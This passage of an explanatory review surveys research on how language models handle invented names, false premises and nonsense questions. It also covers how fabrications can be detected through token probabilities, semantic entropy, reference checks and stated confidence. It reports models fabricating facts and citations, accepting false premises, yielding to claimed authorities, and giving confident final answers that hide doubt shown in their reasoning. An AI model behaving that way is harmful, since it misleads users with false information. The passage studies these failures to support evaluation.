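Other models declined so often that they became less useful. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of these questions about real entities, and GPT-OSS-20B declined 56%. Yet at its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B made up meanings, dates and places for most of Jung and Gonen's invented terms. A model's abstention rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

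Fabrication rates also leave out false statements made in abstentions. Jung and Gonen found such statements in 17% of the sample of abstentions they read. If that share held for a model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions, about 15% of its replies to those questions would be abstentions that contain a false statement, in addition to the 10% that are fabrications. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and mixes several models.

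### Invented names and rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", are useful because models treat them much like rare real ones, which are hard to collect and check in large numbers. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four questions, and two types of concept (terms and names). The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones.

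When declining to answer, most models also used much the same mix of responses for invented concepts as for rare ones. They admitted ignorance, suggested a typing error, asked for context or guessed from the parts of the name. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed and objected only to the detail, for example by replying that it has no particular place of origin.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *HalluHard*. They wrote 350 short questions about art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, they used the same question templates for fabricated items and niche real ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the fabricated items and give wrong answers about the niche ones. A model might decline to say which gallery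 represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by the non-existent Aisha K. Belmonte, but make up the dimensions of "Surface 6" by the real artist Abir Karmakar.

The two findings can both be true, because a correlation measures whether two rates rise and fall together across models, not whether they are equal. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented names, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every model's abstention rate is 30 percentage points lower on the rare names. Jung and Gonen's result means that a model that abstains more than others on invented concepts will probably also abstain more than others on rare ones.

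The rare items may also have differed in rarity. Jung and Gonen capped rare concepts at 15 matches in their corpus. The title of a paper with 40 citations appears in 40 reference lists, on the paper's own web page and in several databases, so Fan and colleagues' niche papers were probably more familiar to the models on the whole. Fan and colleagues suggest that such partial familiarity causes the trouble. Unlike an invented item, a niche one has left some consistent trace in the training data, and a guess about it has a chance of being right.

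If that is correct, wrong answers should be most common for moderately familiar names. They should be less common for names absent from a model's training data, which it declines to answer about, and for famous names, which it answers correctly. Results would then also depend on how much text a model was trained on. Jung and Gonen's comparison relied mostly on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, for which a name with 15 matches may be effectively new. Fan and colleagues tested frontier models, which retain more from a few mentions. Separating these explanations requires testing the same models on names from several frequency bands.

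For a tester, the safe conclusion is that a good score on invented names may overstate how well a model handles obscure real ones.

### False premises about real things

Models also let many false premises pass, although they may have learned the facts that contradict them. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and some mixed. They put each claim to six models in five ways. For the claim about Einstein's prize, the five versions might go like this:

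- Neutral: did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?
- Mild: I think Einstein won it for relativity, is that right?
- Unequivocal: what evidence confirms that he won it for relativity?
- Writing request: write an article on how relativity won Einstein the prize.
- Writing demand: write it now, and cite authoritative sources.

Averaged over all five versions, models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort) of the false claims. For the writing demands alone, the range was 37% to 70%. Models agreed more when the wording was stronger, whether the claim was true or false, so they were responding partly to the user's apparent conviction. Results from the two kinds of writing task are harder to interpret, because a user may knowingly want a one-sided article, and a model can write one without accepting its premise.

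The source a prompt gives for a false claim also seems to matter. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a certain wrong answer. In seven of eight models, this reversed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. Most models switched less often when the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched no more often than usual in either case. The questions themselves contained no false premises, but it would be surprising if models were better at resisting a false premise from a search result or an official-looking document.

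In medicine, the false detail may be in the middle of a long case description, where it is easy to overlook. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) gave six models 300 doctor-written clinical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease. On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases. A cautionary prompt reduced this average to 44%, and reduced the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%.

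Omar and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so that the models always chose the most probable token, but this did not help significantly. Reducing randomness does not prevent a fabrication when the fabrication is the most probable reply. Fan and colleagues also found that temperature made little difference on their longer questions, where Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1.

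### Nonsense, and the dispute over BullshitBench

BullshitBench asks questions that make no sense, such as how much of the variation in a software team's deployment frequency is due to indentation style and how much to the length of variable names. In early 2026, Arena reported results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%.

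By May 2026, the BullshitBench project page listed 156 configurations. The newest was the chat version of GPT-5.5, which pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions, objected partially to 39 and accepted 27. On the benchmark's older set of 55 questions, the same model pushed back clearly on 8 (15%) and accepted 27 (49%). A pushback rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions the tester used.

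Newer models are not always better. Arena reported best results of 15% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 48% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reported that larger models tended to do better, with major exceptions involving DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (397 billion). In a later talk, recorded in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), the benchmark's creator, Peter Gostev, saw no clear pattern by size and said the sample was too small to settle the matter.

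Ashita Orbis objects that the benchmark rewards a style of refusal more than the ability to detect nonsense. Under the grading instructions, a reply that treats the nonsensical terms as a metaphor and then answers gets no credit, so a model that detects the fault can score as badly as one that misses it. Long replies are also at a disadvantage, because the judges consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback. Gemini 3 Pro began one reply by stating that the effect in question was zero, and got full marks. With reasoning on, it called the same question "magnificent", drew on psychology and litigation practice to answer it, and got no marks. Ashita Orbis thinks the second reply reflects deeper understanding, which the grading penalizes.

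The re-analysis suggests that this problem is real but small. The benchmark scores each reply from 0 to 2. If every failed reply with an explicit sign of recognition got 1 point instead of 0, Anthropic's average would rise from 1.35 to 1.36, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78 and DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.48. Under a very loose definition of recognition, which counts any mention of a metaphor or analogy, OpenAI's average would still be only 0.86 and Anthropic's 1.38. Favouritism by the Claude judge does not explain Anthropic's lead, since that judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did. Counting words cannot rule out that a model noticed a fault without mentioning it, but that would not help the user.

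The length argument has a similar weakness. Answering a nonsensical question takes more words than rejecting it, so long replies may be a result of the failure rather than the cause of the low score. In support of this, Gostev found that GPT-5.4's reasoning quite often contained one line questioning the premise, followed by some 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway.

Ashita Orbis is right about the label. "Clear pushback" describes the measurement better than "detection rate", the title of some of the project's charts. The distinction matters for fixing a model, because one that detects the fault in a question but answers anyway needs a different remedy from one that never detects it. It matters less for deciding whether to rely on the reply, as Ashita Orbis accepts. The benchmark's lack of sound questions is a more serious limitation.

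### Whether reasoning helps

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. This improves their mathematics and programming, but its effect on unanswerable questions varies from study to study:

| Source | Comparison | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | Six models, reasoning on and off (or minimal) | All six challenged more false claims |
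| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, on and off | More abstention |
| Fan and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2, on and off | Less abstention |
| *PhantomBench* | GPT-OSS-20B, low and medium effort | Fewer fabrications in completed replies |
| Ashita Orbis, on BullshitBench | 25 pairs of settings | Better in 8, worse in 11, little change in 6 |

Each row compares a model with itself or with its close counterpart. Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models fabricated more than ordinary ones, but the models they compared also differed in training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models abstained less across a broader set of unanswerable questions.

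The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less certain because the model often reached its output limit before replying. At medium effort, its fabrication rate for the meaning of invented terms was 41.0%, down from 54.8% at low effort, but it completed only 80% of the replies. If every unfinished reply had been a fabrication, the rate would have been 52.5%, still slightly lower than at low effort. For dates and places, so many replies are missing that counting them all as fabrications would eliminate the apparent improvement, so it may not be real.

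Reasoning raised the share of false claims that Qwen 3 8B rejected from 55% to 67%, but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 77% to 70%. Part of the gain therefore came from a greater tendency to disagree with any claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim, but by less than two percentage points on false ones.

Reasoning may help when the model has a relevant fact to find, which would explain much of this evidence. The false claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' test contradict Wikipedia articles or published research, and a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to recall the contradiction. The indentation question contradicts no particular fact, so the model is more likely to use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. Gostev suspects that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and much less for recognising that a task should not be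 attempted. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had opposite results on the same questions, which suggests that a model's training matters at least as much as the kind of question.

Reasoning also tends to make the remaining mistakes more convincing. Sathyanathan and colleagues found fewer neutral replies when reasoning was on. They then read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt somewhere in its reasoning, which a user who saw only the final text would have missed. In most of those cases, small errors in the evidence it assembled then built up into a confident wrong conclusion. The model made up evidence in about 12% of the failures, nearly always on the writing tasks.

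### Reading scores for newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to most of these models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes results for some of the successors on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but all its questions have correct answers, so it doesn't measure fabrication on unanswerable questions.

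The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, among all those it failed to answer correctly. A model that always declines when it doesn't know the answer has a rate of 0%.

The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it isn't the share of all replies that are wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 10 and declines 10, its rate is 50%. If another answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 6 and declines 54, its rate is 10%. The first model's rate is five times as high, although it gives only four more wrong answers. For unanswerable questions, the rate is the more relevant number because a model can't offset its guesses with correct answers.

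It is uncertain how well the rate applies to invented names. Jung and Gonen's correlation suggests that a model that guesses about obscure facts will also tend to fabricate answers about invented names. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that frontier models decline questions about invented names more readily than questions about obscure facts. If so, the rate would overstate how often these models fabricate answers about invented names.

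The rate is probably an even weaker guide to how models handle nonsense questions and false premises, because these require a model to object to the question, not just admit that it doesn't know the answer.

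## What token probabilities show

A fabrication rate describes how a model behaves over many questions, but users can't rely on it to judge a particular reply. Token probabilities are an obvious option because the model already computes them for every reply. Developers can combine them into a confidence score, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Both methods catch some fabrications but tend to miss those where the question's wording makes one answer much more likely than the rest.

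### Three scores and the access they need

The most common score is the mean log-probability, which is the average of the natural logarithms of the T token probabilities in a reply:

mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

The mean log probability of the three-token answer in the first section is −0.13, and raising e to that power gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.88. The calculation requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

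Next-token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At each step it is

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. Suppose a model writes a token with a probability of 0.6. If one rival has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If 40 rivals have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15, although the log-probability of the chosen token is the same. Researchers usually average the entropy over the reply. An exact value requires the whole distribution at every step, which in practice means running an open model oneself. Some commercial interfaces return the few most probable tokens, which give a lower bound.

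The third score is the probability of a short answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, ideally added up over every acceptable wording. A yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so researchers often read its probability from the first position of the reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the raw probability of the chosen label in small open models with a normalised version, which divides that probability by the total for all the permitted labels. Switching between the two changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066.

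Normalising the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can mislead when a question is unanswerable. Suppose a tester asks whether an invented novelist wrote in Polish, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02. Most of the remaining probability goes to "I", the start of "I'm not familiar with her". The normalised probability of "Yes" is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, because the calculation leaves out the probability of abstaining. A tester should keep the raw probability as well.

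All three scores depend on what the provider releases. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that early commercial interfaces supplied log-probabilities, but current frontier and reasoning models typically return only text. For those models, repeated sampling is the only one of these methods an outsider can use.

### A birthday and a native language

Suppose a tester asks a model for the birthday and native language of Halina Wrzoskowicz, an invented novelist with a Polish-sounding name, and the model answers both questions. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

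| | Birthday | Native language |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | March 14 | Polish |
| Probability of that answer | 0.12 × 0.06 = 0.007 | 0.94 |
| Plausible alternatives | 365 other days | A few other languages |
| Entropy over the answers | About 5.8 | About 0.3 |
| Basis in fact | None | None |

The name gives no clue to her birthday, so the model spreads its probability over the whole year. It does give a clue to her language, because most novelists with Polish names grew up speaking Polish. As with Valdsholm's university, the 0.94 for Polish is a reasonable estimate for a real person but no evidence that she exists. Flagging answers with a probability below 0.5 would catch the birthday but miss the language, although both are fabricated.

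Averaging token probabilities over a full sentence hides how improbable the birthday is. Suppose the model replies in 12 tokens that Halina Wrzoskowicz was born on March 14. Ten tokens repeat the name or supply grammar, each with a probability of 0.99, and the other two, the month and the day, have a combined probability of 0.007. The geometric mean over all 12 is 0.66. For a similar sentence about her language, where the answer has a probability of 0.94, the mean is 0.99. Averaging narrows the gap between the two answers, so it is better to score only the tokens that carry the answer, or to look at the least probable token.

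### Probabilities in real replies

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured these scores on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The test had 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some covered well-known topics, some covered obscure ones, and 488 concerned events after the model's training data were supposed to end. All the questions were about real things, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models handle invented names like Wrzoskowicz.

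The model always chose the most probable token. It answered 30% of the questions correctly and 51% incorrectly, and declined the other 19%. The average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and about 0.86 for incorrect ones. The two groups overlapped heavily between 0.82 and 0.95, so no cut-off would have separated them well. The average also differed little between well-known questions (0.89) and obscure ones (0.86), although accuracy fell from 62% to 33%. Many replies were full sentences that repeated much of the question, and these predictable words probably diluted the averages and caused part of the overlap.

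The five most confident fabrications had an average token probability of about 0.95. In one, the model named Konrad Adenauer as West Germany's chancellor from 1969 to 1974, but the chancellor was Willy Brandt. In another, the model was asked which 1971 novel by Walker Percy won the National Book Award, and it answered Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*. The answer key listed Percy's *Love in the Ruins*, but Percy won the award in 1962 for *The Moviegoer*, so the question has an unintended false premise.

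Refusals also had high token probabilities. The five most confident ones averaged about 0.94 to 0.96 per token, which makes sense because refusals follow a few stock patterns. Several of these replies went beyond "I don't know" and denied that something real existed. Asked who starred in the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model replied that there was no such film. It was just as confident in denying that Ridley Scott had directed a sequel to *Gladiator*. A tester therefore can't treat a confident denial as evidence that an entity is fictitious. Kazei had more success separating refusals from wrong answers by probing the model's hidden states, which a later section covers.

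Mason and Anand got better results with a test that did include invented entities. They wrote 100 factual questions with known answers and 100 that no model could answer, about non-existent people, fictional diseases, fabricated citations and future events. Across four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, next-token entropy separated the two kinds of question with a pooled AUROC of 0.757. Reply length, which anyone can measure, reached 0.63. Five more models, some much larger, were available only through an interface that returned the top five tokens. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

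An AUROC of this size has some practical value. Without any checking, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable, meaning correct answers or proper abstentions. Checking the 30% of replies with the most suspicious entropy and replacing any fabrications found with abstentions raised the figure to 90.2%. This removed about 60% of the errors, twice what checking a random 30% would be expected to remove. Choosing replies by length instead gave 87.6%, so entropy's advantage over a simple word count was modest.

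It is less clear whether the entropy reflected the lack of an answer or just an unfamiliar subject. The answerable questions included familiar facts such as the capital of France, so the two halves differed in both respects. A question about a real but obscure novelist might produce as much entropy as one about Wrzoskowicz. Separating the two explanations would require questions about rare real entities, as described in the section on test sets.

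Two of Mason and Anand's own findings also limit the method. The signal reversed on citations, where fabricated ones had lower entropy than real ones. Refusals also had low entropy, so the score becomes less informative as models learn to abstain. Mason and Anand argue, without experimental evidence, that entropy is still more trustworthy than text because ordinary training can't change it without also affecting correctness. Ivgi and colleagues suggest a way this could fail. A model may be uncertain internally at first, but once it has committed to a fabrication, it may raise the probability of tokens that fit. The final probabilities would then not show the earlier uncertainty.

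### Asking the same question repeatedly

Sampling methods look for scatter across several replies. If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, even when it draws tokens at random. The difficulty is that one answer can take many forms, such as "Polish" and "She grew up speaking Polish". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words. A simple version, set out in *HalluScan* (2026), has four steps:

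1. Ask the same question K times, each time in a fresh conversation, with random sampling.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, using a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by K to get the group's share, p.
4. Compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

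The counting version needs only the text of the replies. Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but the gain can be small. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the weighted version had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting Falcon-7B's wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with 0.78 for what appears to be the counting version.

Ten invented samples for each of three questions about Wrzoskowicz show how the calculation behaves:

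| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Birthplace | Kraków 6, Warsaw 3, Łódź 1 | 0.90 |
| Native language | Polish 10 | 0 |

The highest possible value for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, so the birthday gets the maximum and the language gets the minimum. Sampling has the same limitation as the token probabilities because the ten answers come from the same distribution. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.94, most sets of ten samples will contain at most one other answer.

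A false premise can make a model's answers even more consistent. If a model is asked ten times what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and it goes along with the premise, it will probably answer "1921" every time. The year is strongly linked to Einstein and the prize, and the error about relativity doesn't change that. The semantic entropy would be zero, as it would be if the question had correctly named the photoelectric effect.

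Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, not wrong answers that the model repeats consistently. Later work suggests that such consistent errors are common enough to matter. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers get the same score of zero as five identical right ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy even when the model had the relevant knowledge. Similarly, when a question contains a false premise about a famous person, the model may have learned the fact that refutes the premise and still not use it.

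A tester can reduce the problem by asking for details that are hard to guess from a name, such as birthdays, page counts and street addresses, because fabricated answers should then vary. Languages, nationalities and genres are easy to guess. However, variation shows only that the model lacks the detail. It may also lack the birthday of a real minor novelist, so getting ten different dates is weak evidence that she doesn't exist, even though it is a good reason to distrust all of them.

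### Tests on invented entities and false premises

Most evaluations of semantic entropy use ordinary questions and ask whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, also included 2,000 questions about invented entities. They tested 46 scores on two Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supplies another useful comparison, with questions about common misconceptions that models tend to repeat. Semantic entropy had these AUROCs:

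| Source | Questions | What the score should separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | TriviaQA | Wrong answers from right ones | 0.79 |
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | Natural Questions | Wrong answers from right ones | 0.72 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Short questions drawn from Wikipedia | Wrong answers from right ones | 0.68 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Common misconceptions | Wrong answers from right ones | 0.58 |
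| Agnimo and colleagues | Invented entities | Fabrications from abstentions | 0.58 |

The papers test different models, so small gaps between their results mean little. The clearest comparison is within Agnimo and colleagues' study, where semantic entropy did worse on invented entities than on ordinary short questions. Semantic density, a related score that measures how similar the sampled answers are without sorting them into groups, fell from 0.75 on the ordinary questions to 0.42 on the invented entities. A value below 0.5 means it tended to rank fabrications as more certain than abstentions. Self-certainty, which is based on how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, fell from 0.56 to 0.50, which is chance level.

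This part of the test contained only invented entities, so these results don't show that semantic entropy fails to distinguish them from real ones. The test measured how well the score predicted whether a model would abstain. A model that abstains in five of ten samples and fabricates in the other five has high semantic entropy, whichever kind of reply the judge grades. A model that fabricates the same answer ten times has zero entropy. Fabrications can therefore easily have lower entropy than abstentions.

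There were also few abstentions to compare with. Llama 2 7B accepted the invented entity in 1,928 of its 2,000 replies and abstained in only 72, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Mistral abstained 125 times and Llama 2 13B 335 times. The researchers kept these old models because another part of their study relied on existing human labels for the models' replies.

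A few of the 46 scores did better. Agnimo and colleagues recommend claim-conditioned probability as a candidate for both short answers and refusals. This score checks whether the alternative tokens at each step would change the claim's meaning, so that a choice between synonyms doesn't count as doubt. But a score's rank on one kind of task barely predicted its rank on another. With the model held fixed, the agreement between rankings on different datasets was only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A score that does well on trivia may therefore not work on invented names.

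The most encouraging result on false premises comes from a score that is impractical to use, because calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) took film facts that Llama 2 models could state when asked directly and altered them to make false-premise questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% on the direct questions to 24.3% on the altered ones. A score based on the meaning of repeated answers predicted which questions would produce a fabrication, with an AUROC above 0.9. But the researchers calculated it by putting all the correct answers into one group and each wrong answer into its own, so the score depends on the grades it is supposed to predict. Ordinary token likelihood, which requires no answer key, was a much weaker predictor, whether they used one reply or averaged several.

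The more recent *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that raw answer confidence was close to chance at detecting false presuppositions. Mason and Anand's higher figures came from a mixture that included invented people and diseases, whose names are unfamiliar to a model. In a question with a false premise, all the words can be familiar, and so can the answer.

Another approach is to score the question, which contains the fault, instead of the answer. *DecoPrompt* (2024) measured the entropy of false-premise questions, including some with fictitious names. But low probability alone doesn't show that a question is faulty, because rare real names and surprising true facts are also improbable.

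Better abstention could also make the remaining fabrications harder to detect, if a model learns to abstain mainly where its answers already looked uncertain. Suppose a model fabricates answers to 40 of 100 unanswerable questions and a score flags 30 of those answers. Training then teaches the model to abstain on 25 of those 30. This is a large improvement, but the score now flags only 5 of the 15 remaining fabrications, so its detection rate falls from 75% to 33%.

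### Checking invented references

Invented papers were an early test case for consistency because a title is specific and easy to search for. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics. They labelled a title as invented if an exact Bing search found nothing. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's were invented.

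They then questioned the same model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct check, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and calculated the share of "yes" replies. In the indirect check, they asked in three separate sessions who the authors were, then had the model estimate how much the lists overlapped. The idea came from how detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. The model should keep naming the same people if it has learned about a real paper, but not if it is guessing.

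For GPT-4, the indirect check had an AUROC of 0.878 and the best direct check had 0.887. The indirect check did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind was effective for the smallest models. These scores are high compared with those for invented entities above, but the task was easier in one respect because the real references were mostly papers and books that the model could recall by title.

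These failures had the same cause as the native-language failure. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many invented titles combined existing ones, so they often suggested a particular author. The check also misclassified real titles as invented when a model could recall the title but not who wrote it.

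Agrawal and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Mason and Anand's finding that fabricated citations have low entropy. Both can be true if the uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens. Most of a citation follows a fixed format, so its average entropy can be low even when the model picks the surname almost at random. Asking the model only for a citation's authors removes most of the predictable text.

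Since then, researchers have measured repetition of whole references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that between 11.4% and 56.8% of references were fabricated, depending on the model, field and prompt. References that appeared in at least two runs of the same prompt were accurate 88.9% of the time, and works that at least three models cited were accurate 95.6% of the time. Agreement between models is probably stronger evidence than repetition across runs because different models are less likely to share an arbitrary guess, though they can still share a stereotype.

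Naser also trained a simple classifier on the text of the references, without token probabilities or a database. It had an AUROC of 0.834 on references from models that were not in its training data. Invented references may therefore be partly recognizable by their form.

For references, a database search is usually better than any of these signals, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model only to split a citation into title, authors, venue and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches and compares each field. The paper cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. A near-copy such as GPT-4's operations research title could still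 get a high match score, because its authors and most of its title are real. But the search also gives the user the real book's title, which three identical answers from GPT-4 would not.

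## What models say when asked how sure they are

A user who can't see token probabilities can still ask any chatbot how sure it is, which takes one extra message. However, the reply is only more text from the same model, and it depends heavily on when and how the user asks.

### Ways of asking

Suppose a tester asks when doctors first identified Marwalk fever, the illness invented earlier to show how a test set works. The tester could ask about confidence in at least five ways:

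| When | What the model rates | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | The question | How confident are you that you can answer this, from 0 to 10? |
| Before answering | Existence | How likely is it that an illness called Marwalk fever exists? |
| While answering | Whether to answer | Give the year only if you are more than 80% sure. Otherwise say "I don't know". |
| After answering | Its own answer | How confident are you that your answer is correct, from 0% to 100%? |
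| In a new conversation | The same answer, now in the user's message | The answer given is 1974. How confident are you that it is correct? |

A confidence rating for the question is the hardest to interpret. A low rating may reflect uncertainty about the date or about whether Marwalk fever exists. A high rating isn't always a mistake, because it may reflect confidence that the model can respond by correcting a false premise. Ratings of existence and of a particular answer are clearer, and a tester can check them against each other. The year 1974 can't be more likely to be correct than Marwalk fever is to exist, so ratings of 10% for the illness and 90% for the year are inconsistent.

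The tester also has to choose whether confidence is expressed in numbers or words. Words can be labels on a scale, such as "low" or "somewhat high", or hedges in the answer itself, such as "might" and "probably". Labels are easy to convert into numbers, but a person or a second model has to judge how confident the hedges sound.

### Ratings before answering

The 2023 study behind UnknownBench gave fairly encouraging results. Liu and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence on each question from 0 to 10 without answering it, and to give a lower rating if the question seemed unanswerable or they weren't sure how to answer it. They also tried a five-point scale with worked examples, in which the capital of France got a 5, reasons why watermelon causes cancer got a 3, and the invented word "pruzwth" got a 1. They settled on the version without examples because examples influenced the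 pattern of ratings.

Most of the models gave lower ratings to questions about non-existent concepts and false premises than to sound questions. Claude 2 and GPT-4 did best and tended to refuse more of the questions they had rated low. The relationship was weaker in open models such as Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2 chat models. Llama 2 models without assistant training could hardly use the scale.

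Even a good model's confidence ratings were too high. Claude 2 correctly answered 13% of the ordinary Google questions it rated 3 out of 10, 42% of those it rated 8 (its most common rating), and 52% of those it rated 9. Higher ratings did go with higher accuracy.

The tone of the answers was less informative than the ratings. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge, as a user would, how confident each answer sounded, and they corrected the judgements they disagreed with. Of 1,014 Claude 2 replies to ordinary questions, 868 got the highest score for sounding confident, but only 42% of those were correct. Apart from outright refusals, the models rarely expressed uncertainty.

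The lower ratings for invented concepts are also weaker evidence than they look. The prompt mentioned unanswerable questions, so it tested whether models could spot them when told to look. Many of the invented names, such as "Ruksoup" and "Sruseoc", don't look like ordinary words, and the real names in the control questions were not chosen to be equally rare, so a model could have given low ratings to anything unfamiliar. With the same prompt, a model might give a low rating to a real but obscure disease and a high one to "Marwalk fever", which resembles many real disease names.

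### Higher confidence in fabrications

In March 2026, Mason and Anand reported a much worse result from asking four open models how confident they were in their answers. Stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers. The AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across the models, so in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher stated confidence about two times in three.

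The test had 200 questions:

- 80 on common facts
- 20 on true facts that sound false, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings
- 25 on fictional people and papers
- 25 on fictional historical events
- 25 involving fabricated citations
- 25 on the future, private matters or impossible things

According to Mason and Anand, models were moderately confident on questions they could answer and less confident on unknowable ones, such as whether it will rain next Thursday. They were most confident on questions about plausible but made-up things, such as a syndrome with an invented name or a conference talk that never took place.

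There is little evidence that this result holds generally, though it would be alarming if it did. Mason and Anand give only the range of AUROCs for stated confidence, with no breakdown by model or type of question, so the reversal could come from all the invented entities or mainly from the citations, where their entropy score was also reversed. The strange but true facts may have lowered the average for correct answers. The four models were also small, and the study tested its larger models only on entropy.

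Other results suggest a weak signal more than a reversed one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that P(True) detected false presuppositions only slightly better than chance. If stated confidence were reliably reversed, a tester could invert it and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, not far below what Mason and Anand got from entropy. Inverting it without knowing where the reversal holds would be reckless, because on other questions it would flag the correct answers.

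Mason and Anand also offer a proof that a model can't always be honest about what it doesn't know. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists and the model should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't, and the model should abstain. If the model sees only the question, it must respond with the same probabilities in both worlds. Honesty with an error margin ε would require

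P(correct answer) ≥ 1 − ε and P(abstain) ≥ 1 − ε

The two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε). This is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model can meet both requirements in that case.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the model behaves identically in both worlds is too strong for most entities. In a world where the study exists, the model may have been trained on it, or on papers that cite it, which would change its probabilities. The proof applies best to things so obscure that the training data contains no trace of them. Even then, the model can still express sensible doubt, although it can't reliably choose the right response in both worlds. The proof also gives no reason to expect higher confidence in fabrications than in facts.

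### Confidence in whatever the model just said

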